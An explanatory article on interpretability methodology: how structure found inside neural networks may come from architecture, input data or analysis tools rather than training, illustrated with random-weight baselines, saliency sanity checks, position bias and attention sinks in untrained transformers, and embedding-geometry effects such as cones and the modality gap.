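# Separating what a neural network learned from what its architecture produces

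## Where structure inside a network can come from

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the architecture (how many weights there are and how the program combines them), fill in random starting values, and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms by examining the network's insides.

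Researchers who study neural networks regularly find structure inside them, such as directions that track the sentiment of a text or attention patterns that recur across texts. Some of this structure also appears in networks whose weights are still at their random starting values, where training cannot be the explanation. Finding structure in a trained network therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned it. Brain researchers faced a similar problem in 2009.

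### The dead salmon and the random BERT

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Scanning software divides the scan into small cubes called voxels and tests each one separately for a change in signal while a photograph is showing. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the usual threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

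At a threshold of p < 0.001, pure noise passes about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false alarms. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false alarms tend to come in clumps that look like an active region. A multiple-comparison correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. Two standard corrections left no active voxels in the salmon, even at relaxed settings. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, the team's later journal article, reports that 193 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used such a correction.

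*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a much-studied language model from Google. The paper uses a version of BERT with entirely random weights, which therefore contains no trace of English or of films, and feeds it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. At every layer, it averages the network's internal numbers over each sentence and extracts the principal components, which are the directions along which the sentences differ most. Some components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper also trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal numbers alone, and the probe did better than guessing on sentences outside its training set.

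The researchers tested every component at every layer using a threshold of p < 0.05, which about one test in twenty passes by chance when there is no real correlation. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the weak correlations they found to survive such a correction.

The probe's success, by contrast, need not be due to chance, because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing the information in it. Two reviews that both contain the word "awful" still have something in common after the same scrambling, and a classifier can detect it. More data would only make the result more significant. The mistake is to conclude from "sentiment is predictable from these numbers" that "the network computes sentiment". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error, which ordinary statistics can handle, from a mismatch between the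 quantity measured and the claim made about it. Comparing the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing exposes the mismatch. In the paper's larger sentiment experiment, no layer of the trained BERT passed that test.

### What a transformer is made of

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit's output for a particular input is called its activation. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still change with the input.

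Before its first training step, a network has random weights, but it still turns any sentence into activations at every layer and into an output, though a useless one. Engineers choose the range of the random values so that signals neither fade out nor blow up as they pass through the layers. Training then measures how wrong the output is, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

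Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in a table called the embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. No block replaces a vector outright. Each one computes something and adds it on, so that every token position carries a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after block ℓ as

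h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Each block has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer. The MLP, or feedforward layer, is a two-layer network that works on each position separately. In the original transformer, it expanded the 512 numbers of the residual stream to 2,048 and then reduced them back to 512.

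A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and often interpret it as a feature of that other network, such as one that is active on legal language.

### Four places a finding can come from

A regularity found in a network's activations may come from the architecture, the input data, the analysis tool or training, and quite possibly from several of these together.

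Architecture-induced structure is any regularity that follows from how a network is built or initialised, whatever its training. Attention provides a clear example. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier ones, and its attention weights must add up to one, so it attends entirely to itself in every head of every layer. This pattern appears for every text, both before and after training.

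Some of the structure inside a network, such as word classes, comes from the input data. "The" is an article no matter what a network does with it. A probe that predicts each token's word class can score well on a BERT with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that much of the word-class information is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

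Analysis tools add structure of their own. One popular type of sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. If a researcher chooses k = 32 and then observes that only 32 latents are active for each token, that sparsity comes from the choice of k. The same problem is less obvious with probes. The standard BERT represents each token with 768 numbers. Given 768 numbers for each of 300 sentences, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels on those sentences, even random ones. A probe's score is therefore meaningful only on sentences it was not trained on.

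The remaining source of structure is learned computation, which is processing that the network performs because training changed its weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using place names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. A probe that predicted latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone captured about 45% of the variation. By the last layer, the figure fell to about 38% with random blocks on top of those embeddings, but stayed clearly higher with the trained blocks. That difference is what training the blocks contributed. The 45% also comes from training, because the embedding table is learned, but the network gets that information by lookup, without any processing by the blocks.

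### Changing one source at a time

Researchers can tell the sources apart by changing one, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the finding remains. For example, they can replace the trained network with an untrained one and repeat the analysis with the same architecture, sentences and tool. If the result is just as strong, training was not needed to produce it. Similarly, they can give a probe arbitrary labels to measure how much it can memorise, or apply the tool directly to the input to measure how much the network adds. Statisticians turn such comparisons into formal tests by treating the altered case as a null, a case in which the claimed property is absent.

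Both outcomes are easy to over-interpret. If a finding disappears in the untrained network, it depends on something training did to the weights, but that may be as simple as changing their overall size rather than their arrangement. Size alone can alter the geometry of activations. Some researchers therefore prefer a re-randomised network, in which they replace the trained weights with random ones of matching mean and variance. Which weights they replace also matters. The Pythia comparison kept the trained embeddings, so it isolated the contribution of the blocks. Randomising everything would have tested the effect of training on the whole network.

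If the finding survives, the trained network may still have learned something of the kind. A trained BERT may well compute sentiment while also passing along the words from which a probe can predict it, and the probe's score could be much the same whether or not BERT computes sentiment. The score is then not evidence for or against learning.

### Weight randomisation and the saliency maps

This type of control became prominent through work on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for the network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a class. By 2018 there were many variants, and researchers often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible.

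Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They re-initialised the weights of trained classifiers block by block, starting from the output, until nothing learned was left, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new pictures, so a map that explains the relation between pictures and labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

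Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed no matter how much of the network the team randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation, also hardly changed. The signed values of integrated gradients and of the product of gradient and input lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible, though, because both methods multiply by the input picture.

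Adebayo and colleagues used a toy network to work out how the architecture could also produce the outlines. The network slides one random 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose neighbouring ReLUs are switched on. In a flat region, the neighbours all switch on or off together, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, which makes the gradient map outline the edges even though the network is untrained.

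The tests established the fairly narrow point that a map that stays the same when the learned weights are gone cannot help anyone debug those weights. Passing is weak evidence that a map is right, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. Whether a method fails also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation picked out the relevant object, and its output differed from its output on a random network. When an image contains a single object, a good map may look the same as a mere outline. The check is still used despite these limits. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it layer by layer to a new image classifier, and Barez and colleagues still count insensitivity to a model's parameters among the reasons to doubt some of these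 methods.

Structure that comes from the architecture is still real and can be important. The toy network does respond differently at edges, and a trained network can build on whatever its architecture provides. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point, citing earlier work in which randomly initialised networks, fitted to one damaged picture and no other data, could remove noise or fill in missing parts. The architecture already favours images that look natural, which an engineer choosing between designs would want to know. But such structure is not evidence of what a particular network learned, because a network that had learned something else, or nothing, would show it too.

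## Mathematical analysis of attention before training

Language models tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle, which researchers call the "lost in the middle" effect. Liu and colleagues showed this in 2023 by moving the document that contained the answer to different places in the prompt. Common explanations are that models learn to attend to the first token, or that their position encoding favours nearby tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a similar U-shaped pattern in an untrained network from the causal mask and the residual stream alone.

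### Four tokens and two layers

Before training, a head's queries and keys are random vectors, and their scaled dot products are all close to zero, so the attention weights are nearly equal. Token i can attend to itself and the i − 1 tokens before it, so each gets a weight of about 1/i. Chowdhury writes this as a matrix M, with M(i,j) = 1/i for j ≤ i and zero otherwise. For four tokens, its rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

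The model predicts the next token from the last position, so the last row shows how much each token counts. After one layer, all four count equally. A second layer multiplies M by itself, and the last position now averages four vectors that are already averages. The first token is part of all four, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so its share is

1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.521.

The fourth token is part of only one of them, so its share is 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.063. The full last row of M² is 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063. Each further layer moves more of the total towards the first token.

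A real transformer adds the attention output to the residual stream, so some of each token's own vector passes through unchanged. Chowdhury gives attention a share a and the unchanged vector a share 1 − a:

N = (1 − a)I + aM,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. With a = 0.5, two layers give N² = 0.25I + 0.5M + 0.25M². Its last row is 0.255, 0.193, 0.161, 0.391, which is a U-shape. The first token still benefits from the repeated averaging. The last token gains 0.25 from the path that bypasses attention in both layers, which no other token can use to reach the last position.

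The model leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation steps, which cannot move information between positions. It also leaves out the effect that changing a token has on the attention weights through its query and key, and keeps only the effect through its value vector. Chowdhury shows that before training the omitted effect is smaller than the one through the value vector by a factor of roughly the square root of the key length. For the 64-entry keys of a small model, the omitted effect is still about an eighth as large, so the derivation needs checking against real networks.

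### Long texts and deep networks

For long texts, Chowdhury replaces the token number with a position x that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the last token. Without a residual stream, one layer spreads influence evenly. With two layers, a token at x contributes to every later position z with weight 1/z, and adding these up from x to 1 gives ln(1/x). Repeating the step for H layers gives

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

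This grows without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end. The residual stream turns it into a sum over paths:

ρ(x) = (1−a)^H δ(1−x) + Σ C(H,r) a^r (1−a)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!, for r = 1 to H.

Here r is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention, and C(H,r) is the number of ways to choose those layers. The first term is a spike at the last token, which comes from the path that bypasses attention in every layer.

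Chowdhury calls the middle of the text a "factorial dead zone" because of the (H−1)! in the first formula. That factor applies in full only to paths that go through attention in every layer, and most paths skip it in some layers. For 24 layers and a token halfway through the text, the first formula gives about 10^−26, while the second with a = 0.5 gives about 10^−4.

The size of the spike at the end depends heavily on a. In a 24-layer network, it is 0.29 if a = 0.05 but only 0.00000006 if a = 0.5, which is about the influence of a single token in the middle of a 2,048-token text. The mask and the residual stream therefore produce a strong U-shape in a deep network only if attention adds fairly little at each layer. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) similarly concludes that masking can favour early positions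 and residual paths can favour late ones, but that neither alone forces a U-shape.

### Why rotary position encoding makes no difference at first

Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens, and a trained head can use this to favour nearby tokens.

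In an untrained network, queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, and the rotations RoPE applies don't change this. The scores therefore have the same distribution at every distance, and the average weights stay close to 1/i with or without RoPE.

The symmetry argument holds only before training. Once queries and keys have preferred directions, rotating them affects attention, and a position encoding that favours recent tokens can strengthen the right side of the U. Chowdhury writes that efforts to flatten RoPE's decay misunderstand the network's geometry, though he does not claim they are useless. The symmetry argument doesn't support his criticism, because those efforts concern trained models.

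### Measurements before and after training

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, an open language model with 24 layers, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. He used gradients to measure each token's influence on the outputs at the last position. The ranking of positions by measured influence was almost identical to the formula's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99 both with and without RoPE. The U-shape also appeared in untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the rotation argument does not apply to it.

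He then compared the untrained Qwen2 with the pretrained version on 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. In one condition, he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without any separator. The untrained network had a smooth U-shape with no change at the joins. The pretrained network kept the overall U-shape but also had sharp spikes at the joins, every 300 tokens. Only the spikes, therefore, require training.

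It is less clear whether the U-shape in the pretrained network is still the original one. The ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that training fails to overcome the architecture. But a tenfold change also means that training altered the shape considerably, and a learned preference for the first and last tokens would produce a U-shape too. He also trained a fresh Qwen2 for 100 steps and found that the middle stayed lower than the ends. That run covered only about 200,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about full pretraining.

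### The rollout theory and the charge of circularity

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply similar mathematics to trained models. Their method, a version of attention rollout, also multiplies one matrix per layer, but the share of attention can differ between layers:

R(t) = (1 − λ(t))I + λ(t)A(t).

A(t) is an average pattern of how information moves between tokens in layer t. The team estimated λ(t) by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the residual stream it is added to.

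The theory was tested on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and on three collections of text, which makes 30 settings. Each test compared the predicted influence of every token with its gradient. The error is the average distance, as a share of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the prediction into the measurement. Predicting influence from attention without a residual stream gave an average error of 0.62, because it put nearly all influence on the first token. Giving attention a fixed share of one half lowered the error only to 0.60, while using the measured shares lowered it to 0.09.

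Two further checks support this. Blanking out one token at a time, instead of using gradients, gave much the same result, with an error of 0.10. The team also multiplied the attention outputs of six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted in advance whether influence would move towards the start or the end. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring the shares did not always help much, however. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model on texts of 2,048 tokens, the fixed share of one half gave an error of 0.15, against 0.14 with measured shares.

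Chowdhury objects that the claim of an architectural bias is "partially circular", since the shares come from trained networks. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that they estimated the shares without using any influence measurement, so they did not fit the theory to the measured influence. This doesn't answer the objection, because training may have shaped the shares. For the models with RoPE, the matrices A(t) also contain learned attention patterns.

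The evidence is better for the five models with ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from each score. In these models, the team could delete everything in the scores that depends on content, leaving the shares as the only learned part. On one of the three text collections, the errors were still only 0.02 to 0.15, so learned attention patterns are not needed to explain most of the shape.

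Herasimchyk and colleagues describe Chowdhury's formula as a special case of their theory, with uniform attention and the same share in every layer. The formula produces a spike at the very last token, whereas trained models have a broader rise towards the end. With any fixed share above zero, the spike fades as layers are added, and all influence eventually moves to the first token. Chowdhury showed that a U-shape can exist without training, and Herasimchyk and colleagues identified a few quantities that predict the shape in trained models. Measuring the shares before training and testing how well they predict the influence profile after training would connect the two results.

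Even then, the architecture would not always produce a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens in which the third attends almost entirely to the second. The predicted influences are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token has by far the most influence.

Neither paper shows that weak influence causes poor retrieval. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, and both studies average it over many texts. A model could therefore respond weakly to middle tokens on average and still find a particular name there when asked for it. Chowdhury says that the gradient does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

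### Attention sinks

In trained language models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. This is called an attention sink. A common explanation is that the model learns it so that a head can do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one even if no token is relevant, and the first token is always available to receive the excess weight.

Chowdhury argues instead that the causal mask is the true origin of attention sinks, but his derivation shows only that an untrained network has a bias towards early tokens. In it, the first token gains influence because many layers are multiplied together, while each head still spreads its attention evenly. At the hundredth token, every head gives the first token 1% of its weight, so the untrained network has no attention sinks.

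*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more specific link to the architecture. Before training, the attention output at position i is roughly the average of i unrelated random vectors. Averaging cancels part of their variation, so the output's variance is σ²/i, where σ² is the variance of a single value vector. The first token has nothing to average with, so it keeps the full variance. Averaging also makes the vectors within a text more alike. The paper confirms the decline in variance in a random attention block and proposes that training comes to favor the first token because its higher variance sets it apart.

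To test this, they trained small Llama-style models from scratch with a correction for the decline. One version multiplied the attention output at position i by √(i/T), where T is the maximum text length, and another multiplied it by √i. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 25% of its attention on average. With uniform attention, that average would be about 13% in a text of 32 tokens and 1% in a text of 512, so an untrained network would have no sinks by this standard either.

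The ordinary model developed many sinks. The first correction nearly eliminated them, and the second greatly reduced them. Performance stayed similar, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the WikiText-2 benchmark, perplexity was 21.3 for the ordinary model, 21.0 with the first correction and 22.0 with the second. On C4, a collection of web text, the figures were 30.4, 30.5 and 28.7.

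The experiment shows that small models can work without sinks and that a simple change to the architecture can prevent them. It is weaker evidence that the variance at initialisation causes sinks. Li and colleagues changed the architecture rather than the starting weights, so the correction can also affect later training. With a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the first correction cuts the first token's attention output to about 2% of its normal size, which could stop a sink from developing regardless of the initial variance. A better test would apply the correction at the start of training and then phase it out.

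Other experiments show how much attention sinks depend on training. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trained two-layer causal transformers to continue a pattern from earlier in a sequence. When only the prediction at the last token was scored, almost no sinks formed, so the causal mask is not enough to produce them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position encoding, and the structure of the key weights. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or moved the sink.

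Giving heads another way to do nothing doesn't always remove the sink. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), each head had an extra learnable option that could absorb attention. Some heads used it, but others still favoured the first token. Sinks also occur in vision transformers, which normally have no causal mask and so no built-in advantage for the first position. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds two types there, one where the head contributes almost nothing and another where it adds shared information to many positions. Letting the network turn down a head's output removed the first type but produced more of the second.

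On balance, training creates attention sinks, and the training objective strongly affects whether they form. The causal mask may well help explain why the sink in language models is usually the first token.

### Training with frozen attention

Uniform attention cannot explain heads that choose tokens by their content. The best-known example is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer mechanism for this. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it, so the position of B receives information about A. In the second layer, the later A attends to the position with that information and retrieves B. Stacking layers of the matrix M cannot perform this search, because M has the same weights for every text.

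*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tested which abilities need learned attention by freezing parts of a transformer at their random starting values and training the rest. One version froze the weights that produce queries and keys. Another, called MixiT, replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that was the same for every input. The table gives accuracy for the first five tasks and perplexity, converted from the paper's logarithms, for the last two.

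| Task | Standard transformer | Frozen query and key weights | Fixed random mixing (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 16 | 22 | 42 |
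| Predicting educational web text (perplexity) | 21 | 24 | 59 |

MixiT failed completely at retrieval. Each test listed up to 30 key-value pairs, and picking a listed value at random would be right about 13% of the time. But MixiT did as well as the standard transformer on addition, brackets and sentiment. A model can therefore learn these three tasks without a useful attention pattern, so success at them is not evidence that its attention heads have learned something relevant.

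In the version with frozen query and key weights, training could still shape the attention patterns indirectly, because the embeddings, value weights and MLPs could learn and so change the vectors that went into the frozen weights. Its attention weights were therefore not random in the way that MixiT's were, and the model did form induction heads. Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to form such circuits. That tendency may come from the architecture, but the induction heads themselves are learned computation, since they appeared through training.

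Full-sized models probably contain both kinds of head. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, paused the training of a 124-million-parameter language model halfway through and looked for the heads whose attention changed least between texts. They replaced the attention patterns of 36 of the 144 heads with each head's average pattern, then resumed training. The final perplexity rose by only 0.8%. The chosen heads were mostly in earlier layers and spread their attention widely, rather like the uniform heads of an untrained network.

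The learned averages still beat random patterns based on position at every replacement rate and time the team tested, although the differences were small when they replaced a quarter of the heads or fewer. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the loss in performance. When the team replaced a quarter of the heads only after training finished, perplexity rose by 8.2%, because the rest of the network had no chance to adapt.

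## Measurements of geometry in untrained networks

The averaging that favours early tokens in an untrained network also affects where its activations lie. An activation vector with 768 entries is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and researchers describe a set of such points by their directions, their distances and the number of dimensions they fill. Untrained networks can produce striking values too, although researchers often treat these measurements as evidence of what a network has learned.

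### The cone effect

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v is their dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

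*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured 5,000 outputs from each of three trained networks, two for images and one for text. The average cosine similarity between outputs of the same network was 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, and no pair's was negative, so the outputs occupy a narrow cone. Untrained networks had even narrower cones. In a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, the average was 0.99 with random weights. Feeding the networks random noise also produced cones, so neither training nor natural data is necessary. Researchers had already seen such cones in language models and usually attributed them to the uneven frequencies of words in the training text.

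A network can preserve the differences between its inputs even when its vectors lie in a narrow cone. If all the vectors have length one, their average cosine similarity is roughly the squared length of their mean, so a high average means that they share a large offset. Subtracting this offset leaves the differences, which a later layer or a probe may be able to use.

### How the cone forms

The offset comes from activation functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently. Take one unit of an untrained network and two unrelated inputs. Before the ReLU, the unit's two values are independent random numbers with mean zero, and we can set their variance to one. Their product is zero on average. The ReLU removes the negative values, so each number now averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and their product averages 1/(2π). The average square is 1/2. Across many units, the cosine similarity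 of the two outputs is therefore

(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

The next layer's random weights roughly preserve angles, so its ReLU receives vectors that are already somewhat similar and raises their similarity to 0.49. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 as layers are added, if there is no residual stream or normalisation. With tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, the similarity stays at zero. Liang and colleagues likewise found almost no cone in networks without a nonlinear function. With sigmoid, whose outputs are always positive, they found a similarity of 0.99 after two layers.

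This also explains why each network has its own cone. The positive averages after the ReLU form much the same vector for every input, and the next layer's random weights map that vector to one direction, which differs between networks because their weights differ.

Attention adds no such offset, but it can strengthen an existing one. After one ReLU layer, the shared part of each token's vector accounts for 1/π of its squared length, and the rest is specific to the token. Averaging T tokens keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the rest by T. The similarity between two unrelated texts becomes

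(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Li and colleagues measured the same value in a simplified network. They then tested 12-layer networks with a residual stream and normalisation. The similarity between unrelated inputs was almost zero with attention alone, 0.25 with MLPs alone and 0.46 with both. The residual stream weakens the effect because it carries the original differences past each layer.

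### The modality gap

CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes the vector for a photograph similar to the vector for its caption and dissimilar to those for other captions, but the image and text vectors still occupy separate regions. All the vectors have length one, and the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and traced its beginning to the cone effect, the tendency of a network's output vectors to lie within a narrow cone. They gave the same data to 25 randomly initialised copies of one architecture and obtained 25 distinct cones. Two encoders with different random weights therefore produce separate groups of vectors before training, even from identical data.

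The initial gap alone cannot explain why a gap remains after training. Liang and colleagues argued that CLIP's training objective preserves it, because moving the two groups closer increased the loss at the temperature CLIP had learned. The model divides similarity scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores.

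In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the initial gap by giving two encoders the same starting weights, then trained them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches at the end of training, the centres of the two encoders' outputs moved 0.75 apart. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07.

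Their explanation concerns pairs that the encoders cannot match correctly. At a low temperature, the loss for such a pair is roughly the similarity of the best wrong match minus the similarity of the right one, divided by the temperature. The encoders can reduce this loss without correcting the match by making all the similarities nearly equal, which bunches one encoder's vectors together at a distance from the other's. Mager and colleagues tried to prevent this by also including wrong matches from the same encoder. When they fine-tuned CLIP with a small share of these, the gap was 0.12 instead of 0.88, and the model still ranked the right caption first about 76% of the time.

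Random cones therefore explain the gap at the start of training, but a gap can also develop without them. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and captions that leave out information in the image. Finding a gap both before and after training doesn't show that the later gap is left over from the earlier one.

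### Favourite tokens and traces of the seed

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final vector with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. If the final vectors all point in roughly the same direction, the tokens closest to that direction should be predicted unusually often. Li and colleagues tested this by giving untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recording each model's top prediction. If predictions were uniformly random over a vocabulary of about 50,000, the most common token would typically appear about four times, or in 0.04% of predictions.

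In GPT-2-style models, the favourite token came up in 2.6% to 10.2% of sequences. The effect was generally stronger in the larger model and with longer sequences, as expected if attention amplifies the shared direction. In the Llama-style model, the favourite came up in only 0.06% to 0.09% of sequences. Li and colleagues describe the preference as robust across architectures. It was statistically significant in both, but large only in the GPT-2-style models. The standard Llama design multiplies the output of its activation function by a second random projection, which can be positive or negative. This should cancel much of the shared offset and may explain the difference.

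The favourite depends on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. In the larger GPT-2 model, the favourite was the same token at all three sequence lengths with one seed, and a different token with another. The team kept the token vectors fixed, so the difference came from the blocks. In a separate test of 100 random models, the token closest to the average final direction was the favourite 76% of the time.

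Some trace of the seed survives training. To detect it, Li and colleagues feed random vectors to two models and select the entries of the final layer that are high on average in both. They then check whether each entry rises and falls on the same inputs in the two models, and compare the correlations with those from random matrices. They trained models from four seeds on the same text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights (p-values below 0.003), and no mismatched pair reached the threshold of 0.01.

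The individual correlations are small, and in an earlier test they overlapped with those between unrelated models. The method can identify a model's origin, but it doesn't show that the seed has much influence on what a trained model writes. The result does mean that two models with identical training may still differ reproducibly because of their seeds.

### Structure that appears only during training

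Architecture can also cause structure that is absent at the start. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, studied this in autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. He trained small ones on photographs and changed only the activation function. One version used ordinary tanh, which acts on each neuron's value separately. The other used

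f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖,

which changes the length of the whole vector but not its direction. The two functions agree for any vector that lies along a single neuron's axis. The first treats those axes as special, however, while the second treats all directions alike.

With ordinary tanh, the activations gradually gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the neuron axes or diagonally between them. Bird counted how many activations lay close to the planes formed by pairs of axes. The number typically rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end. With the rotation-symmetric function, the number stayed near 2,000 and the activations spread more smoothly. He found a similar contrast between two versions of leaky ReLU, a function that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

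Comparing Bird's trained network with an untrained one would not reveal why its activations align with neurons. The layer he measured comes before any activation function, and he designed the rest of the network to favour no direction, so random weights should not produce alignment. During training, the error signal travels back through the later tanh functions and changes the weights of earlier layers. A researcher who made only this comparison would see alignment appear and might conclude that the photographs contain features that correspond to single neurons. The alignment requires training, but its position follows from the choice of tanh. To detect this, a researcher has to vary the architecture while keeping the data and training the same.

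An untrained control also can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the data. The two encoders that started with identical weights had no modality gap before training, so someone relying on this control would conclude that the gap was learned from the digits. Mager and colleagues changed the loss and its temperature, and found that the objective caused the gap.

In Bird's deeper networks with the rotation-symmetric function, some clusters formed, but they did not generally line up with the neuron axes. These clusters may show what structure from the data looks like. Bird also proposes that the usual activation functions may produce many of the interpretable neurons in modern networks. That goes well beyond his evidence, which comes from small autoencoders and relies mainly on visual inspection of density plots.

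### Neuron groups and brain recordings

More elaborate measurements also need untrained controls. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) maps groups of neurons that depend on one another. The method suppresses a group's activity by changing the input and tests which other neurons respond. The links form a simplicial complex, a geometric object in which two linked neurons form an edge, three form a triangle, and larger groups form higher-dimensional shapes.

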